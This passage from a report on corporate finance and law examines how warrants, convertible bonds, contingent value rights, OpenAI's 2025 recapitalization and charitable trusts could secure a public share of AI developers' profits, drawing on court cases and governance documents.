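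The same clause would serve the public badly if a buyout came just before a breakthrough. Suppose the developer in the example is worth $900 billion and its founder buys out everyone else at $900 a share. The public fund's warrants would be worthless, because they only give it the right to buy shares at $1,000. The day before, an investor might have paid billions for them because they still had years to become valuable. Holland mentions that a contract could promise the higher of the merger price and the fair value of the shares, but at a fair value of $900 the fund would still get nothing. It would need a clause that transfers the warrants to the company that buys the developer, or one that compensates the fund for the time they had left.

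### Bonds that turn into shares

O'Keefe and colleagues suggested contingent convertible bonds that would turn into shares when a windfall arrived, with no strike price to pay. Banks sell such bonds to investors who agree to become shareholders in the opposite situation, when the bank runs short of capital.

Suppose the developer gives the fund a $1 bond that converts into 100 million shares once annual profits pass 1 percent of world output. If that happens when the company is worth $2 trillion, the fund gets shares worth $182 billion, twice what the warrants would pay. If it never happens, the fund gets $1. If the stock splits two for one and the bond's terms aren't adjusted, the $182 billion falls to about $95 billion.

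Before conversion, the fund would have no more shareholder rights than the lenders had in the United Artists case. Delaware law treats convertible bonds and warrants alike in this respect. Conversion also depends entirely on the trigger, because there is no strike price to test whether the company has really become more valuable. A company that could keep its reported profits just below 1 percent of world output would save its owners $182 billion.

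### Thirty-six days late

A contingent value right pays cash if a stated event happens by a set date. Companies use these rights mostly in takeovers, when buyer and seller disagree about the worth of an unproven product. The most expensive recent dispute over whether such a right was triggered comes from the drug industry. When Bristol-Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it gave Celgene's shareholders one Bristol-Myers share, $50 in cash and one contingent value right for each share they owned.

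Each right would pay $9 if the US Food and Drug Administration approved three Celgene drugs, each by its own deadline. Bristol-Myers would owe more than $6 billion if all three approvals came on time and nothing if any was late, according to *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

The first approval came on time. The second, for the lymphoma treatment Breyanzi, was due by 31 December 2020, but the regulator did not grant it until 5 February 2021 (Stempel, 2024). By then Bristol-Myers had announced that the rights had terminated.

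Bristol-Myers promised "Diligent Efforts" to meet the deadlines. The holders accuse it of trying to avoid paying by sending information to the regulator late and failing to get its factories ready for inspection. Nobody has proved this. Investors who sued for securities fraud lost on appeal in May 2025 because they had not adequately alleged that the company meant to deceive them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Curbs Investor $6.4 Billion Payout Suit on Appeal* (2025). State judges in New York and New Jersey dismissed other suits in 2024.

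The main lawsuit began in June 2021, and much of it has been about who may sue. The rights had a trustee to act for all the holders. In December 2020, a large holder complained that the original trustee, Equiniti, had ties to Bristol-Myers, and the owners of most of the rights voted to replace it with UMB Bank. Bristol-Myers announced the change, but almost two and a half years into the case it argued that the change was invalid. The contract gave the vote to registered holders, and the register listed nearly all the rights in the name of a central depository's nominee, not the investors who owned them and had approved the change. The judge accepted this argument and dismissed the case in September 2024.

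UMB filed a new suit, and in December 2025 the same judge allowed its claim that Bristol-Myers had breached its duty of good faith by removing the rights from the stock exchange, as Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025) reports. On 13 August 2026, the Second Circuit revived the original suit too, reasoning that Bristol-Myers had accepted UMB as trustee and could not object years later. It sent the case back to the lower court without ruling on whether the company had tried hard enough.

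A trustee is still a good idea for the public, because scattered holders could hardly have kept up a five-year lawsuit alone. But the contract has to state clearly who can appoint and remove the trustee, and the company should have no say in either decision.

The all-or-nothing deadline seems to me the worse flaw in the design, whatever Bristol-Myers actually did.

A delay of 36 days saved the company more than $6 billion, so it had little financial reason to hurry. If the $9 payment had instead fallen by 2 percent for each week of delay, holders would have lost about a tenth of it, and the company would have gained far less from missing the date. A public claim on AI profits could likewise grow in steps as profits rise, like the bands of the 2020 windfall clause.

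### When the debtor keeps the statistics

Argentina's own officials measured the trigger for payments on its GDP-linked securities. Argentina gave these securities to creditors who accepted new bonds in 2005 in exchange for defaulted ones. They paid out for any year in which the economy was larger than a benchmark and grew faster than the benchmark rate. Holders then shared 5 percent of the output above the benchmark, up to a lifetime limit of 48 cents for each dollar of face value. The securities paid billions of dollars in the following years of fast growth.

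In 2014, Argentina's statistics agency moved its calculations from 1993 prices to 2004 prices. It then reported 2013 growth of about 3 percent, slightly below the benchmark rate, and Argentina paid nothing for that year. Investors who held the euro version sued in London. The case was mainly about an adjustment clause, which set out how the benchmark should change when the agency changed its base year. In April 2023, the High Court ruled for the investors and ordered Argentina to pay about €1.33 billion. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in 2024. The UK Supreme Court then refused to hear a further appeal, but the investors still had to collect the money from an unwilling government.

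A developer would have similar power over a trigger based on its profits, since it keeps the accounts and chooses where to report its income. World output isn't a simple measure to use either, because statisticians revise their estimates of it for years. The contract should name an outside body to make the calculation and specify in advance what happens if the method changes.

### Warrants in rescued banks

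The price of a listed share is much harder for a company to dispute, and the US Treasury had far less trouble with its bank warrants. From October 2008, it bought preferred shares in hundreds of banks to steady them during the financial crisis. From the listed banks, it also took ten-year warrants to buy common shares worth 15 percent of its investment, at strike prices based on recent market prices.

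Banks that repaid the government could buy back their warrants at fair market value, with independent appraisers to settle disagreements. The Treasury auctioned many of the others. Goldman Sachs paid $1.1 billion for its warrants in 2009, and investors paid about $950 million for those in JPMorgan Chase. Warrants from the main bank programme raised about $8 billion in total.

The government had unusual bargaining power because the banks needed its money and later wanted to be free of the conditions attached to it. It also sold its warrants early. The JPMorgan warrants, which had a strike price of $42.42, sold for $10.75 each in December 2009. When they expired in 2018, the shares traded above $100, so each warrant was worth about $60. Selling early made sense for a Treasury that wanted to recover the cost of a rescue and get out of banking, but it would defeat the purpose of a fund that holds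 warrants to capture a windfall.

### Federal warrants in AI companies

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, proposed federal warrants in AI companies while running for Congress in 2026. The warrants were part of an "AI Dividend" plan he set out in a campaign memo. Axios reported the memo on 20 April in *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). The plan would fund payments to Americans, job training and oversight of AI. The money would come from a tax on AI use, public stakes in the leading developers, and changes to the tax treatment of AI investment.

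Under the plan Bores describes in *AI Is Moving Fast*, the stakes would be out-of-the-money warrants, which would pay only if the companies were "wildly successful at replacing human labor". He compares the whole plan to fire insurance. Senator Sanders's plan would instead take half the shares outright from any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

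Federal warrants would not be new. Fortune (2026) cites a contested estimate from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration has stakes in 20 companies, some in the form of warrants. Bores will need others to take up his version, however, because he lost the Democratic primary in June. He had 35 percent of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39 percent when the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported the result.

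The best argument for the plan is its timing, because a warrant, like a windfall clause, is cheapest to obtain while success still looks unlikely. But in his article Bores doesn't specify the strike price, number of warrants or expiry date, which determine what the public would get. Ten-year warrants like the Treasury's, for example, would be useless if the windfall arrived in year eleven.

Warrants also insure against job losses less reliably than the comparison with fire insurance implies, because a share price does not measure lost jobs. Suppose the government holds 100 million warrants with a strike price of $1,000 in each of five developers, and each developer has 1 billion shares. If one developer reaches $4 trillion and the rest fail, the warrants pay about $273 billion. If all five compete and each reaches $800 billion, the warrants pay nothing. The industry is worth $4 trillion in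 both cases and may have replaced just as many workers. The same number of free shares would be worth about $364 billion in both cases.

Bores would start the dividend itself when economic measures pass set thresholds, for example after a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work. He wants to keep politicians from deciding when to pay. But if layoffs came before the share prices rose, the payments would be due while the warrants were still worthless, and the tax on AI use would have to cover them. The federal government would also publish the statistics that determine whether it has to pay, the same arrangement that caused trouble in Argentina.

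Out-of-the-money warrants would also give the government a financial interest in risk. Suppose one of the developers, worth $900 billion, can either stay at that value or take a gamble that is equally likely to double it or destroy it. For a shareholder, the two choices are worth the same on average. The government's warrants would pay nothing if the company stayed at $900 billion until they expired, but an average of about $36 billion if it took the gamble. The government would be regulating the safety of the same company. With ordinary shares, it would at least lose money if the gamble failed.

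## What did OpenAI's nonprofit gain and lose by exchanging profit rights for equity?

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged its right to most of the company's future profits for shares and a warrant. This exchange is the main real-world example of the public's claim on an AI developer changing from a promise into property. The nonprofit had not yet received any money from its profit rights because OpenAI was still losing money.

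### A promise with a top rate of 100 percent

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors in the subsidiary got a right to a capped share of its profits. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, anything above 100 times their original stake would have gone to the nonprofit, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

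Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". The nonprofit also reportedly owned about 2 percent of the subsidiary, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign led by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers who oppose the conversion.

The nonprofit's profit rights resembled a windfall clause with a much lower threshold and a top rate of 100 percent. The nonprofit controlled the company that owed it the money, so it would never have to sue, which seemed to avoid the commitment problem. But that control also let the nonprofit's board agree to end the arrangement, and it did so unanimously in 2025.

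OpenAI had at first asked for more, proposing in December 2024 to make the nonprofit an ordinary minority shareholder that would fund work in health care, education and science. Press reports put the planned stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculates as 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, spent most of the next year negotiating with OpenAI before agreeing not to object.

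In the final deal, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft holds roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The deal also removed the caps on profits for everyone.

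### What the two packages would pay

Matt Levine, a financial columnist, estimated that the caps added up to about $272 billion. If so, the nonprofit's old rights would have given it 2 percent of the first $272 billion the company paid its owners, and everything after that. Its new shares give it 26 percent of all such payments. The table compares the old rights with the new shares under different outcomes, leaving out the warrant, later fundraising and the time it takes for the money to arrive.

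| Total the company ever pays its owners | Old profit rights | New shares | Chance of the old promise being kept at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion (modest) | $4 billion | $52 billion | None; the shares always bring more |
| $360 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion | 100% |
| $2 trillion (large) | $1.73 trillion | $520 billion | 30% |
| $30.9 trillion (extreme) | $30.6 trillion | $8.0 trillion | 26% |

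The journalist Garrison Lovely derived the extreme figure from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the calculation in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* and calls it "deeply silly", but it is still useful for showing which package depends on enormous success.

The exchange leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is moderately successful, but the nonprofit loses most of its claim if OpenAI becomes the most valuable company in history. The old rights pay more than the shares once OpenAI's total payout exceeds about 1.3 times the combined caps on investors' returns. Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate of those caps was too low when Levine made it, and new investment would have raised the caps further. If they had reached $1 trillion, the shares would be better for any total payout below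 about $1.3 trillion.

The last column of the table matters more here than it did for a hypothetical windfall clause, because OpenAI made its promise in 2019 and replaced it six years later, before any of the money was due. Anyone who gave the old promise less than about a one-in-four chance of surviving a true windfall in 2025 should have preferred the shares, as long as they trusted the shares to survive.

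### A warrant of unknown size

The warrant is supposed to restore part of the claim on very large profits that the nonprofit gave up. OpenAI says the Foundation will get "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price exceeds the set level at expiry, the more shares the Foundation receives.

A tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years means growth of about 16.6 percent a year, since 10^(1/15) = 1.166. If the number of shares stayed the same, a company that started at $500 billion would then be worth about $5 trillion. If new issues raised the number of shares by half, the company would have to be worth $7.5 trillion for the share price to rise tenfold. In Taylor (2025), *Built to benefit everyone*, the chair of OpenAI's board refers instead to "a valuation milestone", which would be easier to reach if it meant the value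 of the whole company.

Sources also differ on when the share price must be up tenfold for the Foundation to get extra shares. OpenAI says "after 15 years", while Not For Private Gain describes a tenfold rise within 15 years. If the shares reached twelve times their starting price in 2033 and fell to eight times by 2040, the Foundation would get extra shares under the campaigners' reading but none under OpenAI's. OpenAI's wording is probably the better guide, because it ties the number of shares to the price at expiry.

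The number of shares the warrant covers is the most important missing term. PitchBook (2026), in an analysis for investors, complains that without it nobody can model how much the warrant would dilute them. OpenAI has also not published the exact starting price, the adjustments for share splits, large dividends and spin-offs, or what happens to the warrant if someone buys the company before 2040. As the Level 3 and United Artists cases showed, terms like these can decide whether a warrant pays anything.

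EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), citing a tax filing from late 2026, reports that the Foundation had about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in "rights" to shares at the end of 2025. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, describes the holdings as equity and warrants, so the $26.8 billion is probably an estimate of the warrant's value.

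The size of the warrant can therefore be estimated very roughly. Under the standard option-pricing formula with a 4 percent interest rate, a 15-year warrant with a strike price ten times the current share price is worth about a fifth of a share if annual volatility is 40 percent, which is fairly steady for a technology company, and about three quarters of a share if volatility is 80 percent. On those assumptions, $26.8 billion would correspond to a warrant on between 7 and 24 percent of the company. If the filing simply counted the market price of the shares covered, the warrant would cover about 5 percent.

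If the warrant covered 10 percent, with a strike price of ten times the starting price, it would pay about $2.4 trillion in the extreme future. Part of that would come out of the value of the Foundation's own shares, so its total would rise from $8.0 trillion to about $9.8 trillion, still less than a third of what the old rights would have paid. No warrant with this strike price could have matched the old rights, because they started to pay at $272 billion. Even if the Foundation received every dollar of the company's value above $5 trillion, it would end up with $27.2 trillion.

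### Was it a fair price?

Bret Taylor, the board's chair, says that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The best evidence for this is that it entered 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months, and has committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. A smaller sum now could be worth more than trillions later if money can do the most to make AGI safe before it arrives.

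OpenAI also argues that ordinary equity makes it easier to raise capital, and it went on to raise $122 billion in March 2026. A smaller share of a bigger company could leave the nonprofit better off. Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have refused to buy capped shares, but sees no reason why that required lifting the caps on existing investments. That objection seems right as far as it goes. Existing investors may have had enough bargaining power to insist on lifting their caps, but in that case the nonprofit gave up profit rights to solve a problem in its earlier contracts.

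Mowshowitz puts the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and sees a plausible case for more than $500 billion. A loss of $250 billion when the company was worth $500 billion would mean the old rights were worth $380 billion, or 76 percent of the company's value. A loss of $500 billion would imply the same percentage at the $1 trillion valuation he considers for a stock-market listing. He had earlier argued that a fair exchange would leave the nonprofit with over half the shares.

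The caps support the direction of his argument, but not the exact figure. If the company was worth $500 billion and other owners could never have received more than $272 billion, at least $228 billion of its value belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit received shares and a warrant worth about $157 billion. But OpenAI has never published the caps, and investors may have valued the company at $500 billion partly because they expected the caps to be removed. The nonprofit probably accepted less than its old rights were worth on paper, though how much less depends on how likely anyone was to honour them.

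No outsider seems to have settled that question. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who belong to a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, object in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser confirmed the price. They warn that a court or regulator could still order OpenAI to transfer more equity, and report that California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued to undo the conversion, but *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had filed it too late.

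### What the Class N shares protect

The Foundation's ordinary shares bring it money, but its control comes from separate Class N shares. Only the Foundation holds these, and they let it appoint and remove the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists six things the company cannot do without the Foundation's written approval while the Foundation holds the Class N shares.

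| The company needs approval to | What it can still do without approval |
|---|---|
| Amend its corporate governance guidelines | Depart from them in practice, unless someone enforces them |
| Amend the charter article that states its mission | Decide how to pursue the mission |
| Sell itself, or sell material assets of the group taken as a whole | Make smaller sales, and perhaps license its models |
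| Issue more Class N shares | Issue other kinds of shares, subject to the next row |
| Issue or create shares that vote on electing directors | Issue shares without that vote, authorise more Class B shares, or use Class B shares to pay for an acquisition |
| Change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder | Make changes that harm all shareholders equally, or harm the Foundation only as an owner of ordinary shares |

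The last of these consents applies to changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". Juniper was able to use a merger to get around Benchmark's veto because the veto lacked such clear wording. OpenAI could not remove the Foundation's control this way. Mowshowitz, who criticizes the price, thinks these protections are about as robust as anyone could have hoped for.

The six consents protect the Foundation's control much better than its money. None of them keeps its stake at 26 percent, and it has no listed right to receive free top-up shares or to buy part of a new issue. The company can sell as many non-voting shares as its charter allows. The consent over harmful amendments covers the Foundation only "in its capacity as a holder of Class N Common Stock", so it may not cover an amendment that hurts the Foundation's ordinary shares or its warrant. The memorandum says that "definitive documents"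 describe the consents further, so private contracts may contain further terms.

New shares could also rank ahead of the Foundation's. OpenAI says all its shareholders now own the same type of traditional stock, but the charter authorises about 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Creating more preferred shares would not need approval under the listed rights, as long as they carried no vote on directors.

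The ordinary shares support the Foundation's control in one way, by making it harder for other shareholders to remove directors. Those shareholders cannot appoint directors, but Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. While the Foundation owns 26 percent, just over 90 percent of the other shares would have to vote together to do this. Aguilar and Bracy note that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and keep control, but two thirds of the other shares would then be enough to remove directors. In either case the Foundation could appoint replacements, so shareholders could disrupt the board more easily than they could take control of it.

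The memorandum also requires the company to let the Foundation use, free of charge, the models, research, staff and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. The Foundation might not be able to buy this access later. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the agreement alone.

### The same directors on both boards

All these rights depend on the Foundation's willingness to use them. When the exchange closed, seven of the Foundation's eight board members, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth, computer scientist Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. If the company wants to sell new voting shares, seven of the eight people deciding whether the Foundation should approve the sale may already have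 approved it for the company.

The memorandum also reflects the closeness between the nonprofit and the company. It is an agreement between the attorney general and the nonprofit, but a deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, part of the commercial business, signed it for the nonprofit. Directors on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties, given by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the directors are loyal to the company, the power to appoint the company's board becomes "effectively meaningless".

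California required that, within a year, at least one more director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same condition for Delaware. In September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had not named such a director. OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. The group also found no sign that the nonprofit had a chief executive or any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

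The attorneys general are therefore the main outside check. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces its Class N rights
- moving either headquarters out of California

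Notice gives the attorney general time to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and go to court before a deal closes, but not the power to veto it. Such notice would have helped minority shareholders in several of the Delaware cases, who learned too late to stop anything. The list of events that require notice does not mention ordinary share issues, changes to the warrant, or a sale of the Foundation's 26 percent stake. Charity law still applies to those, and the attorney general could sue if the directors wasted the Foundation's assets. Members of the public are not parties to the memorandum, and a future attorney general could end it with the nonprofit's written consent.

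California's attorney general agreed not to object to the deal based partly on OpenAI's own statement that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The attorney general reserved all rights and could reopen the matter if important facts turn out to be missing or false.

### Does the warrant reward speed?

The Safety and Security Committee can delay or stop the release of an AI model. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the committee's parent, the Foundation, a reason to allow a release when caution would better serve the public.

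The worry is most serious if the share price has to rise tenfold within 15 years, because a delay could then push the rise past the deadline. If only the price in 2040 counts, holding back a model for six months in 2027 matters much less. The payout also seems to start small and grow as the price passes the set level, so narrowly missing that level would not cost the Foundation billions. A warrant still makes gambling more attractive, but so did the old profit rights, which paid the nonprofit almost nothing until OpenAI was hugely successful and nearly everything afterwards. Owning 26 percent of OpenAI gives the Foundation more to lose if a gamble destroys the company, so the exchange as a whole may have given it more financial reason to be cautious.

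As a partial safeguard, the charter requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The Foundation is a shareholder, so the rule should also keep them from considering its warrant. Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that nobody had resisted. OpenAI has not explained what counts as a safety decision, so outsiders can't tell how often the rule applies.

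### The stake since the exchange

OpenAI's public account gives the Foundation's stake only at closing, when it was 26 percent, but the March 2026 funding round allows a later estimate. According to Stocktwits, investors paid $122 billion for new shares, and the company was valued at $730 billion before the investment and $852 billion after it. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares and nothing else changed, its stake fell to 26 × 730 ÷ 852, or about 22.3 percent. Issuing more shares to staff or for acquisitions would reduce it further.

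The Foundation's stake still gained value. At the new valuation, its 22.3 percent of OpenAI is worth about $190 billion, up from $130 billion for its stake at closing. This is consistent with Not For Private Gain's September figure of close to $200 billion. Assuming OpenAI issued few new shares before the round, the share price had risen by about 46 percent in five months. To reach ten times its price at closing by October 2040, it would have to grow by about 14.1 percent a year from March 2026, rather than the original 16.6 percent.

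Almost all this wealth is still in shares that the Foundation cannot sell on a stock exchange. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but in September Altman ruled out going public that year. He thought the moment "ill-advised" given concerns about AI safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). A listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares to fund grants, and would give everyone a daily share price to measure the warrant against.

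A listing would also test the Class N shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over the board, and its committee's contractual rights over safety, would survive one. If investors or bankers wanted those powers weakened before a listing, the company would need the Foundation's approval, and California would get 21 days' notice. Most of the people deciding for the Foundation would also be directors of the company.

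## Do escrow and trusts put shares beyond the company's reach?

The OpenAI Foundation owns its shares outright, but most of the people who decide what to do with them also sit on the company's board. A developer could instead hand the public's shares to an outsider. An escrow agent would hold them until a stated event occurred and then pass them on. A trustee would own them immediately and have a legal duty to use them for the public.

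### Four ways to set ten shares aside

Suppose the founder of a company with 100 shares wants the town library to have 10 shares once it finishes a new building.

| Arrangement | Who owns the shares while the library builds | Who usually votes and gets the dividends meanwhile | Can the founder call off the gift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares reserved for later issue | Nobody, because they do not exist yet | Nobody | Yes, if the board agrees |
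| Revocable trust | The trustee | Whoever the trust deed names, often the founder | Yes |
| Escrow | The founder, subject to the library's claim | The founder | No, but the shares return if the library never finishes |
| Irrevocable trust | The trustee | The trustee, for the library's benefit | No, unless the deed says so |

A company that "reserves" shares only promises to leave room for them under its charter's limit on the number of shares it can issue. The intended recipient gets nothing until the company issues them.

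The founder can take shares back from a revocable trust at any time, even though the shares exist and a trustee owns them. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 602* lets the person who sets up a trust revoke it unless the deed expressly calls it irrevocable. The Illinois General Assembly's *Sec. 602* sets the opposite default, allowing revocation only if the deed provides for it.

Under New York law, the founder keeps legal title to shares in escrow until the library meets the conditions, as the US District Court for the District of Delaware explained in *Matter of TTS, Inc* (1993). Until then, the library has an "equitable interest", a right to receive the shares once it has done its part. The founder can normally go on voting the shares and collecting dividends, which could last for decades if the stated event were an AI windfall. If the developer issued new shares into escrow, Delaware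 law would stop it from voting them while they belonged to it. The agreement would have to give the votes to someone else, who could be the chief executive.

In an irrevocable trust, the company's register lists the trustee as the shareholder. The trustee must follow the deed, act only for the beneficiaries, and refuse if the founder asks for the shares back. But the trust adds no rights beyond those the shares carry. A trustee with 5 percent of the votes can be diluted or forced to sell like any other small shareholder, whether the trust holds common shares or super-junior equity.

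### When the giver goes bankrupt

Escrow has protected property in some bankruptcies. In the 1970s, TTS, a New York company, put $25,000 into escrow for its president, Jarvis Slade. Slade invested the money, and by 1990 it had grown to about $462,000. TTS filed for bankruptcy in 1989 and tried to recover the money. The court refused because a bankrupt company's creditors can get only what the company had, and TTS had little more than a bare legal title.

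The First Circuit's *In re NTA, LLC* (2004) applied the same principle to ownership of a whole company. NTA owned Concourse Communications, which ran wireless networks in airports and was worth more than $20 million. After a dispute over a loan, NTA put its entire stake in escrow. If NTA did not find a new lender by a set date, the escrow agent had to give the stake to the existing lender two business days after receiving notice. NTA missed the date and filed for bankruptcy before the two days were up. It still lost Concourse because the agreement gave it no way to block the release.

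These rulings depend on state law and on each agreement's terms. Donovan, writing for the law firm Weil, reports that another federal appeals court found no uniform rule that keeps escrowed funds out of a bankruptcy. Blank Rome's *Escrow Agreements* adds that a court may ask whether the original transfer was voidable, as a gift can be if the giver was insolvent.

This protection matters for an AI developer's own shares mainly if a founder or parent company deposits them. If the developer itself goes bankrupt, its shares will probably be worthless wherever they are held.

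### The terms that decide whether the transfer is real

A developer can call a trust irrevocable and still keep most of its influence through the other terms.

| Term | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments | The developer and the trustees can agree on any change | A court and an independent outsider must both approve |
| Trustees | The developer fills vacancies and can dismiss trustees | Outside bodies do both, and the developer has no say |
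| Votes | The trustees must vote as management recommends | The trustees decide |
| Release | A company officer certifies the event | An outside accountant certifies it, and the shares are released by a fixed date in any case |
| Merger | The deed covers only the original shares | Any cash or new shares received stay in the trust |
| Governing law | The developer can move the trust elsewhere | Only the trustees can move it, with a court's approval |

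Standard forms written for other purposes may contain several of the weak versions. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Form 46-201F1* (2015) is an escrow agreement for insiders of companies about to list their shares. It stops them from selling too soon, but they keep their votes and dividends. The company can dismiss the escrow agent by giving notice, and early release depends partly on a certificate from a company officer. These terms are reasonable in Ontario because regulators must accept any new agent and approve nearly all amendments. A developer that copied the form for a public gift would have the same powers without the regulators' oversight.

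### Who sues on behalf of humanity?

An ordinary private trust needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify, because they enforce it. A trust for "humanity" has to be charitable, since a charitable trust can serve a broad public purpose without naming anyone. That purpose must still count as charitable in law. Relieving poverty or improving health would qualify, but paying everyone the same sum, rich or poor, might not.

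The state's attorney general normally enforces a charitable trust. *Whose Public?* (Brody, 2004) traces this role to an old English doctrine that the king supervised charities and acted through his attorney general. American attorneys general today are usually elected politicians, and *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) argues that supervising charities brings them few political rewards.

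When an attorney general does act, it may be for people other than the beneficiaries. In 2002 the Hershey Trust, which funds a boarding school for poor children in Pennsylvania, owned about 30 percent of the Hershey chocolate company and had over 75 percent of the votes. That July its trustees planned to sell the stake and spread the money over other investments. Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. The attorney general, who was running for governor, sued to stop the sale because he thought it would hurt the local community.

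He won a preliminary injunction that, according to *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, barred any agreement that could commit the trust to selling Hershey shares. The trustees abandoned the sale, and the share price fell to $65. Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. Their figures come from share prices, so they leave out whatever the town would have lost if a buyer had closed factories.

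The attorney general also wanted to give lawmakers time to change the rules. According to the Herald-Standard's *Attorney general urges judge to block Hershey Foods sale*, he was drafting a law that would let trustees consider the community before selling a controlling stake.

The Hershey Trust kept its shares out of other companies' hands. Fortune (2016) reported that when the food company Mondelez bid $23 billion for Hershey in 2016, the trust had 81 percent of the votes and no sale was possible without it. A trust can hold shares for generations, but the Hershey Trust controlled its company, and a trust with 5 percent of an AI developer would not.

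The deed can reduce the public's dependence on the attorney general by naming another person or body who may sue, which trust lawyers call a protector. The deed could also name a few charities that must receive the money, because New York courts let people sue over a charitable fund if they belong to a small, sharply defined group with a special interest in it. In one case, the trustees of a foundation for the employees of certain companies tried to move its assets to another foundation that would not help individuals. The employees were able to sue even though the attorney general had no objection to the move.

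A protector would need its own money and regular reports from the trustees, because legal claims expire. Musk sued OpenAI after a three-year deadline had passed, so the jury never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Testing a trust with 5 percent of the shares

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion puts 5 percent of its shares, worth $25 billion, into an irrevocable charitable trust. The three trustees live in the United States, England and Singapore and decide by majority. They save the dividends until the developer's annual profits pass 1 percent of world output, then release the shares to a body that spends the money on the public.

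The developer needs to win over only two of the three trustees. If it fills vacancies and one six-year term ends every two years, it can replace a majority within four years. Letting the trustees choose their own successors is safer, but two friendly trustees could still choose a friendly third.

Different decisions need different voting rules. Suppose each trustee has an independent 20 percent chance of coming under the developer's influence. The chance that a majority of the three do is about 10 percent, and the chance that all three do is below 1 percent. The deed should therefore require all three to agree before the trust sells shares to the developer or accepts an amendment. One trustee should be enough to file a lawsuit or to ask an outside accountant whether profits have passed the threshold. If those steps also needed unanimity, the developer could block them by influencing just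 one trustee, and the chance that at least one comes under its influence is about 49 percent. These figures assume that the trustees are independent of each other, which is unlikely if the developer chose all three.

Friendly trustees could also have a respectable reason to sell early. Klick and Sitkoff explain that modern trust law treats putting too much money into one investment as close to an automatic breach of duty. More than half of the Hershey Trust's wealth was in one company, and this trust would start with all of its wealth in one. Trust law consists mostly of default rules that a deed can override, according to *Oregon UTC and Comments* (2006), so the deed should expressly allow the trustees to keep the shares. Otherwise they could sell the shares back to the developer a year before a breakthrough and justify the sale as prudent.

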